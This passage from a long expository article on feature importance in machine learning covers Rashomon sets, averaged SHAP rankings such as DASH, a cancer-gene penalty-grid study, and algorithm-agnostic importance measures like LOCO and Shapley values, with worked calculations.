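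Fisher and colleagues had also used bootstrap samples, to put the 95% intervals around their Broward County ranges. Donnelly and colleagues instead use them to build a full distribution of importance. For each sample they find the good models and calculate the share of them in which the feature's importance is at most some value k. They then average that share over the samples:

RID(k) = average over samples of [ good models with importance ≤ k / all good models ]

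Repeating this for every k shows which values are common among good models and which occur only in a few models or a few samples. The paper's formula implies that 471 bootstrap samples are enough to estimate the share for a given k to within 0.075 with 99% confidence. (The paper gives the confidence as 90%, which would require only 267 samples.) This margin covers only the error from drawing a limited number of bootstrap samples, not the possibility that the original 124 cases were unusual.

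The method counts every good model in a sample equally, so if the class contains hundreds of nearly identical trees, their shared pattern dominates the distribution. A value can therefore be common among good models without being likely to be the true one. To connect the distribution to the data-generating process, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models whose errors are close to those of the true process give features similar importance. This assumption fails when two features are exact copies, since weights of 2 and 0 predict as well as weights of 1 and 1. For close copies, the assumption is useful only if the tolerance is very small.

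### How to choose the tolerance

The most obvious objection to all these methods is that the tolerance is arbitrary. In the worked example, raising the tolerance from 1% to 5% more than doubles the width of the range at a correlation of 0.9. Fisher and colleagues used 10% for the COMPAS scores, and other researchers commonly use 5%.

An analyst can reply by showing the range at every tolerance, as Fisher and colleagues do in a graph for Broward County. The tolerance at which the range first reaches zero is especially useful. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.19, because the best linear model without X1 has an extra error of 0.19. This extra error is the LOCO importance of X1, and it does not depend on the choice of tolerance.

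Statistical theory can also supply a tolerance in some cases. Fisher and colleagues point out that if the loss is the correct log loss and the reference model is the one that fits the sample best, then with a tolerance of 1.92 divided by the number of cases, the range of a model's characteristic, such as one of its weights, is a standard 95% confidence interval. For 1,000 cases, that tolerance is about 0.002. The interval covers the values that the best model might plausibly have, given the limited data, and it shrinks as the data grow. A 5% tolerance instead shows how much importance can vary among models that someone would accept as good enough, and more data will not make that variation disappear. Much of the apparent arbitrariness in choosing a tolerance comes from not deciding which of these two ranges to measure.

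*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces an algorithm that produces trees from best to worst and can stop after any number, so an analyst can choose how many models to list instead of setting a tolerance. With only ten features and a maximum depth of four, a Rashomon set can contain more than a trillion trees. Earlier software listed them in no particular order, so an analyst who guessed too large a tolerance could wait a long time for an unmanageable list.

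Arslan and colleagues tested how many trees are enough by comparing importance scores from the best tree alone, the best 100 and the best 10,000. They used 29 datasets, with 20 bootstrap samples of each. They scored each feature by how much the errors of the whole list of best trees rose when they removed that feature.

| Agreement with the scores from 10,000 trees | Best tree alone | Best 100 trees |
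|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity of the top five at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 datasets | 26 of 29 datasets |
| Rank correlation of all features (Kendall's version) at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 datasets | 17 of 29 datasets |

A hundred trees were usually enough to identify the top five features, but often not enough to order the rest. The experiment doesn't show how many trees an analyst needs to find the lowest and highest importance of a feature, because the score describes the list as a whole, and the extremes may come from unusual trees far down the list. Fixing the number of trees makes the calculation manageable, but it doesn't settle how good a model has to be, because the same number corresponds to a different tolerance in each dataset.

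### Which model classes to include

A narrow range can still mislead if the model class is too limited. In the earlier example, the outcome is X1² + X2 and the features are independent. X1 has no correlation with this outcome, so shuffling it leaves the expected error of every linear model unchanged. The model class reliance of X1 among linear functions is therefore [0, 0] at any tolerance, but the best unrestricted model gives X1 a permutation importance of 4.

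Fisher and colleagues tested milder violations by fitting linear models to relationships with increasing curvature. Their intervals covered the true importance at the intended rate up to moderate curvature, by which point intervals from refitting a single linear model had begun to fail. With stronger curvature, both kinds of interval failed. More data generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

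A natural response is to include more model classes, which the definition allows. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) do this in *CASHomon Sets* with an algorithm that searches over model classes and their settings together. Their candidates for the COMPAS data included two kinds of decision tree, XGBoost, neural networks, support vector machines and penalised logistic regression. A model entered the set if its error was within 5% of the lowest error from any class. The set contained 178 XGBoost models, 66 neural networks and 33 decision trees of one kind, with a few models from each of the other classes.

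Ewald and colleagues compared this set with a Rashomon set that contained only small decision trees. They scaled the scores so that each model's most important feature scored 1. A yes-or-no feature based on whether a defendant had any prior convictions scored near 0 or near 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the mixed set. A likely reason is that the data contain several overlapping features about prior convictions. A small tree has room for only one or two of them, but a larger model can rely partly on each.

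Adding a model class does not always widen the range, because if the new class contains a better model, the standard for a good model rises and some of the old models no longer meet it. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, tree-based models were not accurate enough to enter the mixed set, so a range computed from small trees alone would have described models that an analyst had reason to reject.

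Unlike the original definition, the mixed sets include only models that the chosen algorithms produce from the data as the settings vary, so they can miss other good models in each class. For example, a set built only from ridge models would miss all the unequal divisions of weight between exact copies of a feature, although these predict just as well. The learning algorithm therefore still affects the range, though less than it affects a single ranking. Ewald and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how the tolerance changes the mix of models.

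### Features that nobody measured

All the good models in a class may rely on a feature only because the data lack a better one. In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) give an example from a credit dataset released by the scoring company FICO. When the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only feature, its importance was clearly above zero, but after the researchers added other features, the range of its importance included zero.

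Their method, UNIVERSE, extends the range to allow for unmeasured variables. Suppose the missing variable is whether a borrower has a steady job. The relationship between the measured features and default may then differ between borrowers with and without one. If the analyst can set an upper limit on the error that each group's true relationship would have when applied to everyone, both relationships belong to the Rashomon set with that limit. The method takes the lowest and highest importance in this larger set and widens the range at both ends, by an allowance for sampling error and another, called τ, for differences in importance between the groups:

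[ lowest − τ − sampling error, highest + τ + sampling error ]

Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which they had created a hidden variable, so they knew the true importance. The intervals covered it in more than 80% of runs, as intended. But they gave the method the correct error limit and τ, which an analyst with real data would have to guess.

They then examined the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. It was important to every nearly optimal small tree in the FICO data. The best tree had an error rate of 29%. With τ set to zero, the range of the score's importance reached zero once the error limit rose to 32%. With a larger τ, it reached zero at a lower limit. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other, more understandable features could easily replace the score. The calculation supports a weaker claim, that the data cannot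 rule out such a replacement. A bank would still have to find, collect and test the new features.

### What to do with a wide range

These additions tend to widen the ranges. In the simulations by Fisher and colleagues, the intervals were typically two to four times as wide as those from refitting a single model. Sometimes a wide range is correct, because a narrow interval around one model's score would hide real alternatives. A wide range can also settle a practical question. The range of 0.55 to 4.35 shows that every linear model within 5% of the best uses X1, although it does not show how much a model should use it.

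If the range is wide because features are correlated, the analyst can use a conditional version of model class reliance. Fisher and colleagues base this version on conditional permutation importance, which leaves out information that the other features also carry. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.9 and a 5% tolerance, it narrows the range for X1 from 0.55–4.35 to 0.19–0.57.

The analyst can also shuffle the correlated features together, as Fisher and colleagues did with race and sex. Shuffling X1 and X2 as a pair gives an importance of 7.6 in the best model and between 6.7 and 8.5 across all the good models. The data therefore determine the pair's importance to within about 12%, even though they barely constrain how much of it is due to each feature.

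## What an averaged ranking reports

Many analysts need a single ranking to publish or act on, which a range of importance does not provide, so they train a set of models, average each feature's scores across the set and rank the features by their averages. The models may differ in their random seeds, training data (as in cross-validation) or settings, such as the strength of a penalty. The averaged ranking is usually more stable than a ranking from one model, but what it describes depends on which of these the analyst varied.

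### The DASH procedure

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging as a way round their theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Their method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), gives up completeness by allowing ties. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train 200 XGBoost models with randomly drawn settings. Each tree may use only 10% to 50% of the features, so different models have to rely on different members of a correlated group.
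2. Keep the models whose validation score is close to the best one, within 5% on most real datasets.
3. Choose up to 30 models that use the features in different ways, by starting with the most accurate and repeatedly adding the one least like those already chosen.
4. Compute the SHAP values of the chosen models for the same cases and average them.
5. Check how much each feature's SHAP values vary between models, relative to its average importance.

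The case for averaging rests on a standard result. If M independently trained models each give a feature a score with variance σ², the sum of the scores has variance M·σ². Dividing the sum by M divides its variance by M²:

variance of the average = M·σ² / M² = σ² / M

The average score from 25 models has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single model's score. A median would be safer if a few models were faulty, but Caraker and colleagues calculate that it needs about 57% more models than a mean to reach the same precision when scores are normally distributed.

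Averaging made feature rankings much more consistent on the breast cancer data. Caraker and colleagues repeated each method 50 times on one fixed division of the data and compared the resulting rankings. The mean rank correlation was 0.376 for a single tuned model, 0.862 for retraining one configuration with different seeds and averaging the results, and 0.925 for DASH. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9 between features, averaging over seeds did as well as DASH, which is a more complex method, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging.

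### How many models to average, and when to report a tie

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which they report brings the flip rate below 1%. If Δ is again the average gap between two features' scores and σ its standard deviation, the flip rate for an average of M models is

flip rate = Φ(−Δ·√M / σ)

| Average gap, in standard deviations | 1 model | 25 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
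| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.15 | 44% | 23% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% | below 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

By this formula, 25 models are enough only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations. The 1% figure comes from simulated data in which the gaps between features were much smaller than that, so it is surprisingly low. The graph's caption applies the 1% threshold to the relative variation of the scores, which is a different quantity.

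Other results from the same paper are less favourable. In another simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. On Taiwanese credit-card data the average flip rate was 4%, but two monthly bill amounts still changed places 16% of the time. For the perimeter and area of cell nuclei in the breast cancer data, the rate was 30% with 25 models and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artefact, because the researchers trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 was the same. By their formula, it would take about 120 models to bring this pair's rate down to 5%.

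If two features are interchangeable, averaging shrinks the difference between their scores but does not determine which one comes out ahead. Caraker and colleagues prove that the averages are equal when the set of models is balanced, meaning that each feature in a group leads in the same number of models. Real sets are rarely balanced exactly, so software that sorts the averages will still rank the features.

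The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie. Caraker and colleagues suggest dividing the average gap by its standard error, σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the gap across M models, and treating the pair as unresolved if the result is below 1.96. Suppose the average gap is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 25 models the ratio is 1, so the features tie. With 400 models the ratio is 4, so one feature ranks above the other. An analyst with enough computing time can therefore break almost any tie by training more models, even if the difference is too small to matter or exists only in that sample of data.

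### Why a stable ranking can be wrong

Models trained on the same dataset are all affected by the chance patterns in it. If two features matter equally in the population but one predicts slightly better in the sample, averaging over seeds will rank that one higher. In the experiment that crossed seven datasets with seven training seeds, DASH reduced the variation due to training by 86% but the variation due to the dataset by only 31%. Averaging over folds only partly corrects this, because any two training sets in a ten-fold cross-validation share eight-ninths of their cases.

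A ranking can also be wrong because the procedure is biased toward a certain answer. Caraker and colleagues measured DASH's accuracy by its agreement with a list that gives equal credit to all five features in each correlated group. They acknowledge that equal credit is a choice, and that if a model uses one feature but not its near-copy, an explanation that credits only the first is legitimate. They also point out that limiting the features available to each tree spreads credit by design.

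Equal credit was reasonable in their simulation, where the outcome depended on the average of each group. But suppose the outcome depends only on A, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with A. In an extreme version of the procedure, half of the linear models are trained only on A and half only on B. If the outcome is noisy enough for both halves to pass the accuracy filter, the average gives B 90% as much importance as A. Training more models makes that figure more precise but does not bring B's importance closer to zero, even though B adds no information once A is known.

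### Ten thousand models of cancer genes

Settings can have a similar effect. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) studied logistic regressions with a ridge penalty that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of samples. Bensmail split the data into training and test sets in 100 ways and fitted models with 100 penalty strengths to each training set, which gave 10,000 models. For a given training set and penalty, this kind of model has a single best solution, so it doesn't depend on a random seed.

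The models classified 98.4% of test samples correctly on average, and accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between those with strong and weak penalties. But their top-ranked genes differed. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions for the strongly penalised models, and in none for the weakly penalised ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 divisions for the strongly penalised models and 87 for the weakly penalised ones.

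Bensmail then simulated 50 analysts following a common practice in genomics. Each analyst took ten divisions of the data and used the models for ten penalty settings on each division, then averaged the 100 explanations and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports.

The cause was the grid, the list of settings that the analysts tried. The software sets the penalty through a number, C, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. The grid ran from 0.01 to 10, and only one of its ten values was in the range of strongest penalties, where C is about 0.016 or less. Suppose one gene scores 10 in that range and 1 elsewhere, while another scores 3 everywhere. If one setting in ten comes from that range, the first gene averages 1.9 and ranks below the second, but if five do, it averages 5.5 and ranks above.

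Bensmail repeated the simulation with the grid centred at seven different values of C, for a total of 350 simulated analysts. For each report, the closest model was the one among those averaged whose own top 50 shared the most genes with it. The centre of the grid predicted the C of that model with a rank correlation of 0.92. Four of the seven positions show the pattern:

| Centre of the grid (C) | C of the closest model (median) | Share reported of 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties | Share reported of 4 genes specific to weak penalties |
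|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0015 | 86% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0071 | 43% | 59% |
| 1 | 0.033 | 19% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16% | 100% |

The choice of grid could change which experiments a laboratory runs. Suppose a researcher sets aside the 25 genes that all the models favour and takes the next ten for further study. Grids centred at 0.01 and 10 gave lists of ten that shared an average of 2.4 genes, although the mean accuracy of their models differed by 0.06 percentage points.

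Some evidence suggests that the missing genes matter. HMGCS2 was less active in tumours at 24 of 30 collection sites and more active at 2. Boosted trees, a different model class, also recovered most of the genes specific to strong penalties. The strongly penalised models were 0.21 points more accurate, which is small next to 98.4% but amounts to about an eighth of the errors. These results don't prove that a model using HMGCS2 gives a better account of the biology, but they do show that 50 reports can all omit a gene that distinguishes tumours from normal tissue.

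The reports also did not match any single model. A typical report shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest model. In 43 of the 50 reports, the genes typical of strong and weak penalties were combined more fully than in any of the 100 models behind the report, though this measure depends partly on only four genes from the weak-penalty side. Bensmail concludes that the reported explanation does not belong to any model whose accuracy anyone had tested. This is a problem only if readers take the average for an explanation of a model.

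Bensmail's simulated analysts averaged signed scores, so the scores of a gene that counts towards cancer in some models and against it in others can cancel out. Many published workflows average absolute values instead, which Bensmail did not test on these models.

Some researchers count how often a gene recurs instead of averaging its scores. Bensmail kept only genes that were in the top 50 of at least 70% of an analyst's models. About 24 remained, and none were among the 11 genes specific to the strongest penalties. Those 11 could not reach the 70% threshold because only a tenth of the models used penalties that strong.

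### An average that resembles none of its models

Bensmail also reconstructed Lewis and Kemp's 2021 workflow, which predicts resistance to radiation from the activity of 22,835 genes in 915 tumours. Bensmail retrained the model on 20 random samples of the patients, averaged the absolute SHAP scores and took the top 50 genes. The resulting list is not the one Lewis and Kemp published.

Of the 20 models, the closest match had 23 of those 50 genes in its own top 50, and no gene on the list was in every model's top 50. Any two models had about nine top-50 genes in common. Changing the patients used for the explanations affected the lists much less than changing the model. When Bensmail explained one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, the top-50 lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.89. For two models explained on the same 40 patients, the similarity was 0.11.

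The average ranking was closer to the nearest model's ranking than the models' rankings typically were to each other, so it was a reasonable central summary, even though those rankings had little in common. Averaging many more retrained models would probably produce a more stable ranking without making the individual rankings agree.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

The results for DASH and for the gene models are compatible because the models varied for different reasons. When only the seed changes, the models differ only by chance, and averaging reduces that noise. Bensmail's boosted trees differed only in their seeds, and their explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means that two sets of scores are proportional), so an average represents them well.

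A change of penalty is not noise of this kind. On a given dataset, the average over a large number of models approaches

Σ over settings [ share of models with that setting × expected score at that setting ]

Adding more models reduces the random error around this sum, but the analyst chose the settings and their shares. The analyst also chose the model class, the features and the accuracy filter.

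DASH also includes such choices. Its lists of settings allow tree depths from 3 to 12 and learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3, and its third step gives extra weight to unusual models. The 1/M rule assumes independent draws, an assumption that fits plain retraining better than a procedure that selects each model by comparing it with the others.

Thesis X treats an importance score as the product of one algorithm at one moment. Averaging over seeds removes much of the dependence on the moment, but the averaged score still describes a training procedure.

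### What to disclose about the models

Bensmail objects to averages only when readers can't see what went into them. Analysts should therefore report the model class, the number of models, their accuracy and exactly what varied between them. If settings varied, they should list the grid and how many models came from each part of it. They should also state whether they averaged signed or absolute scores, and how they scaled them.

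Readers also need to know how well the average represents the set. Bensmail recommends reporting how similar the explanations are, whether they change with a setting, and how much of the final list appears in any single model. For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the group's total importance, the estimated flip rate within it, and a warning that the order inside the group is unreliable. For debugging a model already in use, they recommend showing that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

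The gene study's list would be more useful with a note that it averages results across ten values of C from 0.01 to 10, that only one of those values represents the strongest penalties, and that the closest single model contains 41 of the 50 genes. A separate list for each value of C would also show where HMGCS2 drops out, and would require no new models.

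## Importance defined without reference to any one algorithm

An average over many models still describes a training procedure, so a more direct reply to Thesis X is to define importance before choosing one. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define it as how much less accurate the best possible prediction is without a feature. The best possible prediction depends on the population, and algorithms are only ways of estimating it.

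### A population quantity

Under squared loss, the best possible prediction is μ(X), the average outcome among everyone with the same features. Let μ₋ⱼ(X) be the average among everyone who shares all the features except feature *j*. The importance of *j* is then

ψ(j) = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

where E means the average over the population. This is LOCO with ideal functions in place of fitted models. The errors Y − μ(X) average to zero for every combination of features, so the formula simplifies to

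ψ(j) = E[(μ(X) − μ₋ⱼ(X))²]

The importance of feature *j* is the average squared change in the ideal prediction when *j* is missing. Dividing it by the variance of the outcome gives the drop in R², the share of variance that the features explain. For the outcome X1² + X2, the importance of X1 is 2, so a linear model that gives it 0 has produced a bad estimate.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues list seven formulas for this quantity, which statisticians also call the total Sobol' index. They include LOCO, half the conditional permutation importance and a version that averages the feature out of the predictions. All seven give the same number when computed with ideal functions. (The first formula as printed uses the variance of the outcome, which would count random noise as importance. It should use the variance of the ideal prediction.) Reyero Lobo and colleagues conclude that a model's errors affect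 the estimate of importance but not its definition.

On this view, the first premise of the argument from Thesis X is true only of estimates. Two polling firms can report different levels of support for a candidate even though the electorate has one actual level of support. Accepting the second premise then doesn't undermine this view, because the population quantity stays the same whichever algorithm an analyst uses to estimate it.

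### How to estimate it

Williamson and colleagues recommend a procedure called cross-fitting:

1. Divide the data into several parts, such as five.
2. Train one model with all the features and another without the feature of interest, using four of the parts.
3. Measure how much worse the second model predicts on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as test data, and average the results.

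The models should be as accurate as possible, so Williamson and colleagues use the Super Learner, a weighted average of the predictions of several algorithms, with weights chosen by cross-validation. They combine the predictions before computing importance, whereas the averaged rankings in the gene study came from combining importance scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues cite recent work by Paillard and others, which found that combining predictions first is generally better.

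Flexible algorithms usually bias any estimate that relies on them, and statisticians often have to correct for this. Williamson and colleagues prove that the common measures of accuracy need no correction here, because the ideal function maximizes accuracy and small departures from it barely reduce accuracy. If a model's predictions typically miss the ideal ones by 0.1, for example, its expected squared error is only 0.1² = 0.01 above the minimum.

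Some measures do need a correction, such as a model's accuracy when some patients' outcomes are missing. The analyst first predicts how likely the model is to be right for each patient. For patients with known outcomes, the analyst then adds the gap between the actual and predicted result, giving more weight to the kinds of patients whose outcomes are often missing.

The confidence interval comes from the variation between cases. Suppose that in 10,000 held-out cases, leaving out a feature raises the squared error by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√10,000 = 0.008, so the 95% interval runs from 0.034 to 0.066.

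This interval fails for a feature with no importance, because the two ideal functions are then identical, the differences between the models shrink towards zero, and the normal approximation no longer holds. Williamson and colleagues therefore measure the full model's accuracy on one half of the data and the reduced model's accuracy on the other half, so the difference always contains ordinary sampling noise. This makes the test valid but weak. With 2,000 cases and a feature that raises the best possible accuracy from 89% to 90%, a test at the 5% level would detect the feature only about 18% of the time.

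Verdinelli and Wasserman avoid splitting the data by widening the interval on each side by the outcome's standard deviation divided by √n. They call all the known remedies, including their own, ad hoc. In large samples, even a trivial feature becomes statistically significant, so Williamson and colleagues suggest testing whether importance exceeds a minimum that matters in practice. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, from October 2026, adapts their theory to testing many features at once.

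### Do different algorithms reach the same answer?

Williamson and colleagues tested this in simulations with a yes-or-no outcome and two independent features. The best possible accuracy was about 93% with both features and 69% without the stronger one, so the stronger feature's true importance was 0.236. They estimated it with a correctly specified regression, an additive model, a random forest and the Super Learner, on samples of 100 to 4,000 cases. With cross-fitting, the bias of all four methods approached zero as the samples grew, and their 95% intervals came to cover the true value at the intended rate. Without cross-fitting, the intervals from the random forest and the Super Learner did not cover it at that rate.

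The researchers then applied the method to an antibody against HIV, using 611 laboratory viruses and 13 groups of features of the viruses' outer protein. They estimated how much each group helped to predict whether the antibody would neutralise a virus, beyond what could be predicted from the virus's region of origin. The same five groups ranked highest whether the researchers measured accuracy or the chance of ranking a random pair of viruses correctly. As they expected from laboratory experiments, one of the five contained the sites where the virus attaches to human cells. However, the scores and their p-values depended heavily on the measure.

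In theory, different algorithms converge on one answer under four conditions:

- The data are independent draws from one population, and every analysis uses the same features and the same loss.
- Each algorithm can approximate the ideal function both with and without the feature.
- The typical distance between the fitted and the ideal predictions shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases.
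- The analyst measures accuracy on data that the model has not seen, or uses only simple models.

The third condition ensures that the squared distance shrinks faster than sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 cases, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, the same as 1/√n.

That condition is hard to meet. Verdinelli and Wasserman use a standard result that the distance shrinks like n^(−τ/(2τ+d)) for a function of *d* features with smoothness τ, roughly the number of times the function can be differentiated. The distance therefore shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) only if τ exceeds d/2. With 20 features and a smoothness of 2, the rate is only n^(−1/12), so reaching a distance of 0.1 would take about a trillion cases, ignoring constants. This is a worst case, and algorithms can do much better when only a few features matter or when their effects simply add up.

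Some algorithms need a lot of data to estimate importance accurately, even on simple problems. Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated an outcome equal to 5W, minus twice the sum of 20 other features, plus noise. Random forests from three software packages underestimated the importance of W, and the error grew as the features became more correlated. A linear regression would have avoided this error because the outcome was linear in the features. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore fit a linear regression first and use the forest only for what the regression leaves unexplained.

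The algorithm can still affect the published number in a finite sample. If a feature's true importance is 0.02, and the full model's error is 0.03 above its minimum while the reduced model's is only 0.01 above its own, the estimated importance is zero. The usual confidence interval does not account for this error. A sensible check is to repeat the analysis with a different set of algorithms. A large change in the estimate suggests that at least one of the fitted models is far from the ideal function.

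### Correlated features and Shapley values

Removing the algorithm from the definition does not determine how to divide credit between correlated features. Suppose again that the outcome is X1 + X2 plus noise, and that both features have variance 1. Each of the scores below is an exact fact about the population:

| Correlation | LOCO, each feature | Normalised LOCO, each feature | Shapley share, each feature | LOCO, both together |
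|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.99 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 0 | undefined | 2 | 4 |

LOCO falls towards zero because each feature can increasingly replace the other, and exact copies both score zero. These scores correctly measure what a bank would lose by dropping one column, but a reader could easily take them to mean that neither column matters.

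The normalised version is the modified LOCO that Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend. It divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In a linear model, this gives the feature's squared weight. When features are exact copies of each other, the result is 0/0. Verdinelli and Wasserman think this is the right outcome because no data could show how much each copy matters, though they call this a matter of opinion.

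The Shapley share, which SAGE estimates, averages a feature's LOCO values over all the smaller models that contain it. It gives copies of a feature equal credit, and Williamson and colleagues mention it as an option for correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that most of the smaller models predict badly, so it is unclear why they should count. They add that a Shapley share of 7.2 has no plain meaning, whereas a LOCO of 7.2 does.

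SAGE assigned importance to an irrelevant feature in the earlier simulation, and Verdinelli and Wasserman give a more extreme case. Suppose ten features are exact copies, and the outcome is the sum of nine of them. The outcome's variance is 9² = 81, and the Shapley rule gives each of the ten features 8.1, including the unused one. The paper's own figure is too high because it isn't divided among the features. The example is less damaging than it looks, since the unused copy predicts the outcome as well as any other.

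Both papers suggest scoring correlated features as a group. In the table, the importance of the pair changes little as the correlation rises from 0.9 to 1, while LOCO for each feature falls from 0.19 to zero.

### What a zero or non-zero score allows an analyst to conclude

Most published importance scores come from an ordinary fitted model. Ewald and colleagues worked out what such scores can tell us about the data-generating process, and under which assumptions. "Best possible" in the table means that no other function has a lower expected loss.

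| Score | What a non-zero value shows | What a zero value shows |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | the feature adds information to the others, if both models are the best possible under squared or log loss | it adds none, if both are the best possible under log loss |
| Conditional permutation importance | the feature adds information to the others, whatever the model | it adds none, if the model is the best possible under log loss |
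| Leave-one-covariate-in (the feature alone against no features) | the feature is informative by itself, if both models are the best possible under squared or log loss | it is uninformative by itself, if both are the best possible under log loss |
| Permutation importance | the feature is informative by itself, if it is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome | it is uninformative by itself, under that condition, if it is also independent of the other features overall and the model is the best possible under log loss |

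The second row matters most for Thesis X. If a feature adds no predictive information to the others, swapping its values between people who match on all the other features leaves the statistical pattern of the data unchanged, so no model's expected error can rise. A rise in error is therefore evidence that the feature adds information in the population, even when the model is poor. In practice, the analyst has to estimate which people are similar enough to swap, and mistakes in that estimate can produce false positives.

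The other rows require a model that Ewald and colleagues say is virtually impossible to build with certainty. They also doubt that the most complex model available is always the answer, because such models contain almost unlimited interactions between features.

A score that looks like zero on a chart may not be zero. In the guide's simulation with two irrelevant, nearly identical features, the outcome was X4 + X5 + X4·X5 plus noise, and X4 was a slightly noisy copy of X3. By Ewald and colleagues' own equations, both X4 and X5 add information once the other features are known, though they state that only X5 does. Without X4, the lowest possible squared error triples, from 0.01 to 0.03. That rise of 0.02 is only 1% of the rise for X5, so it almost disappears on a chart scaled to the top feature. An analyst would need a confidence interval, or at least the raw numbers, to notice it.

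### Confidence intervals for SHAP

Mean absolute SHAP normally describes a fitted model, but it too can be defined for the population. In *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) apply the SHAP formula to the ideal prediction function and construct confidence intervals for the average absolute or squared SHAP value.

The simple approach of averaging the absolute or squared SHAP values of a good model works less well than it does for LOCO, because SHAP values are not at an optimum and small errors in them don't cancel. If a person's true SHAP value is 3 and the estimate is 3.1, the square is 9.61 instead of 9, so an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 0.61.

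Whitehouse and colleagues add two corrections, one for errors in the estimated SHAP values and one for errors in the model. They detect the model's errors from the gaps between predictions and real outcomes. The remaining bias depends on products of errors, so for the mean squared SHAP value, roughly speaking, it is enough for errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), as with LOCO.

It is harder to get a reliable interval for the mean absolute value, which analysts use more often than the mean square. The absolute value function has a sharp corner at zero, and many people may have SHAP values of zero, since a feature can be irrelevant to them. Whitehouse and colleagues replace |φ| with the smooth curve |φ|·tanh(β|φ|), which gets closer to |φ| as β increases, and they let β grow with the sample size. This requires more accurate SHAP values. If the values are not too concentrated just above and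 below zero, the errors have to shrink faster than n^(−3/8), which is 0.03 for 10,000 cases, compared with 0.1 for the mean square. An analyst who wants a reliable interval therefore has a reason to report the mean square.

Correlated features are again a problem, because SHAP combines some of one person's features with the rest of another's, and the proof requires that such combinations not be too rare in the real population. Features that are exact copies of each other violate this requirement. For two normally distributed features, the condition already fails at a correlation of 0.5, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. The intervals may still work when the condition fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

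### Rankings from weak models

If importance is a property of the population, a model's low accuracy can have two causes. The outcome may be hard to predict from the available features, in which case even the ideal function predicts poorly, but its importance scores are still correct. Or the model may be far from the ideal function, for instance because the sample is small, in which case the model's scores are unreliable.

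Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, tested the difference by weakening random forests in two ways. They removed either cases, by repeatedly halving the sample, or features, starting with the most important. At each step they compared the impurity-based ranking of the features with the original, averaging over 100 bootstrap samples.

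The first experiments used three artificial datasets of 10,000 cases, in which 20 independent features had weights proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. Removing features could lower performance to between 0.6 and 0.7, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, with almost no effect on the order of the remaining features. When cases were removed instead, the ranking deteriorated quickly once performance fell below about 0.8. In one dataset, a forest with only ten features scored 0.62 and still separated most neighbouring features in the ranking, while a forest trained on only ten cases failed to do so despite its higher score of 0.68.

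The results were mixed on six real datasets of 198 to 1,569 cases, covering conditions such as heart failure, breast cancer and inflammatory bowel disease. Removing features disturbed the ranking less than removing cases in three datasets and more in the other three. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. Lee and colleagues suspected that correlated features were responsible, because removing one changes the importance of the others. When they deleted highly correlated features before the comparison, the results shifted in favour of removing features in 16 of 20 comparisons.

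The result for missing features was almost certain on the artificial data, because the features were independent and their effects added up. The true ranking for the real data is unknown, so there the experiment measured only whether a ranking changed. The experiment also used only one algorithm. Still, it suggests that it is useful to ask whether more cases would improve a weak model. The Lending Club models scored only about 0.67, but if that is because nobody can foresee which borrowers will lose their jobs, the low score is no reason to dismiss their rankings.

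Later tests, such as the stability study by Gan and colleagues, compare more algorithms. Reyero Lobo and colleagues ran experiments with boosted trees, forests, neural networks, the Super Learner and TabICL, a recent model for tabular data. They report that the scores that should in theory be zero for irrelevant features generally agreed on which features were irrelevant. Neither study repeats the comparison between missing features and missing cases.

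### What the quantity still depends on

De Unánue and Sobrino could reply that people still choose the population, the features and the loss. This is true, and each choice can change the ranking.

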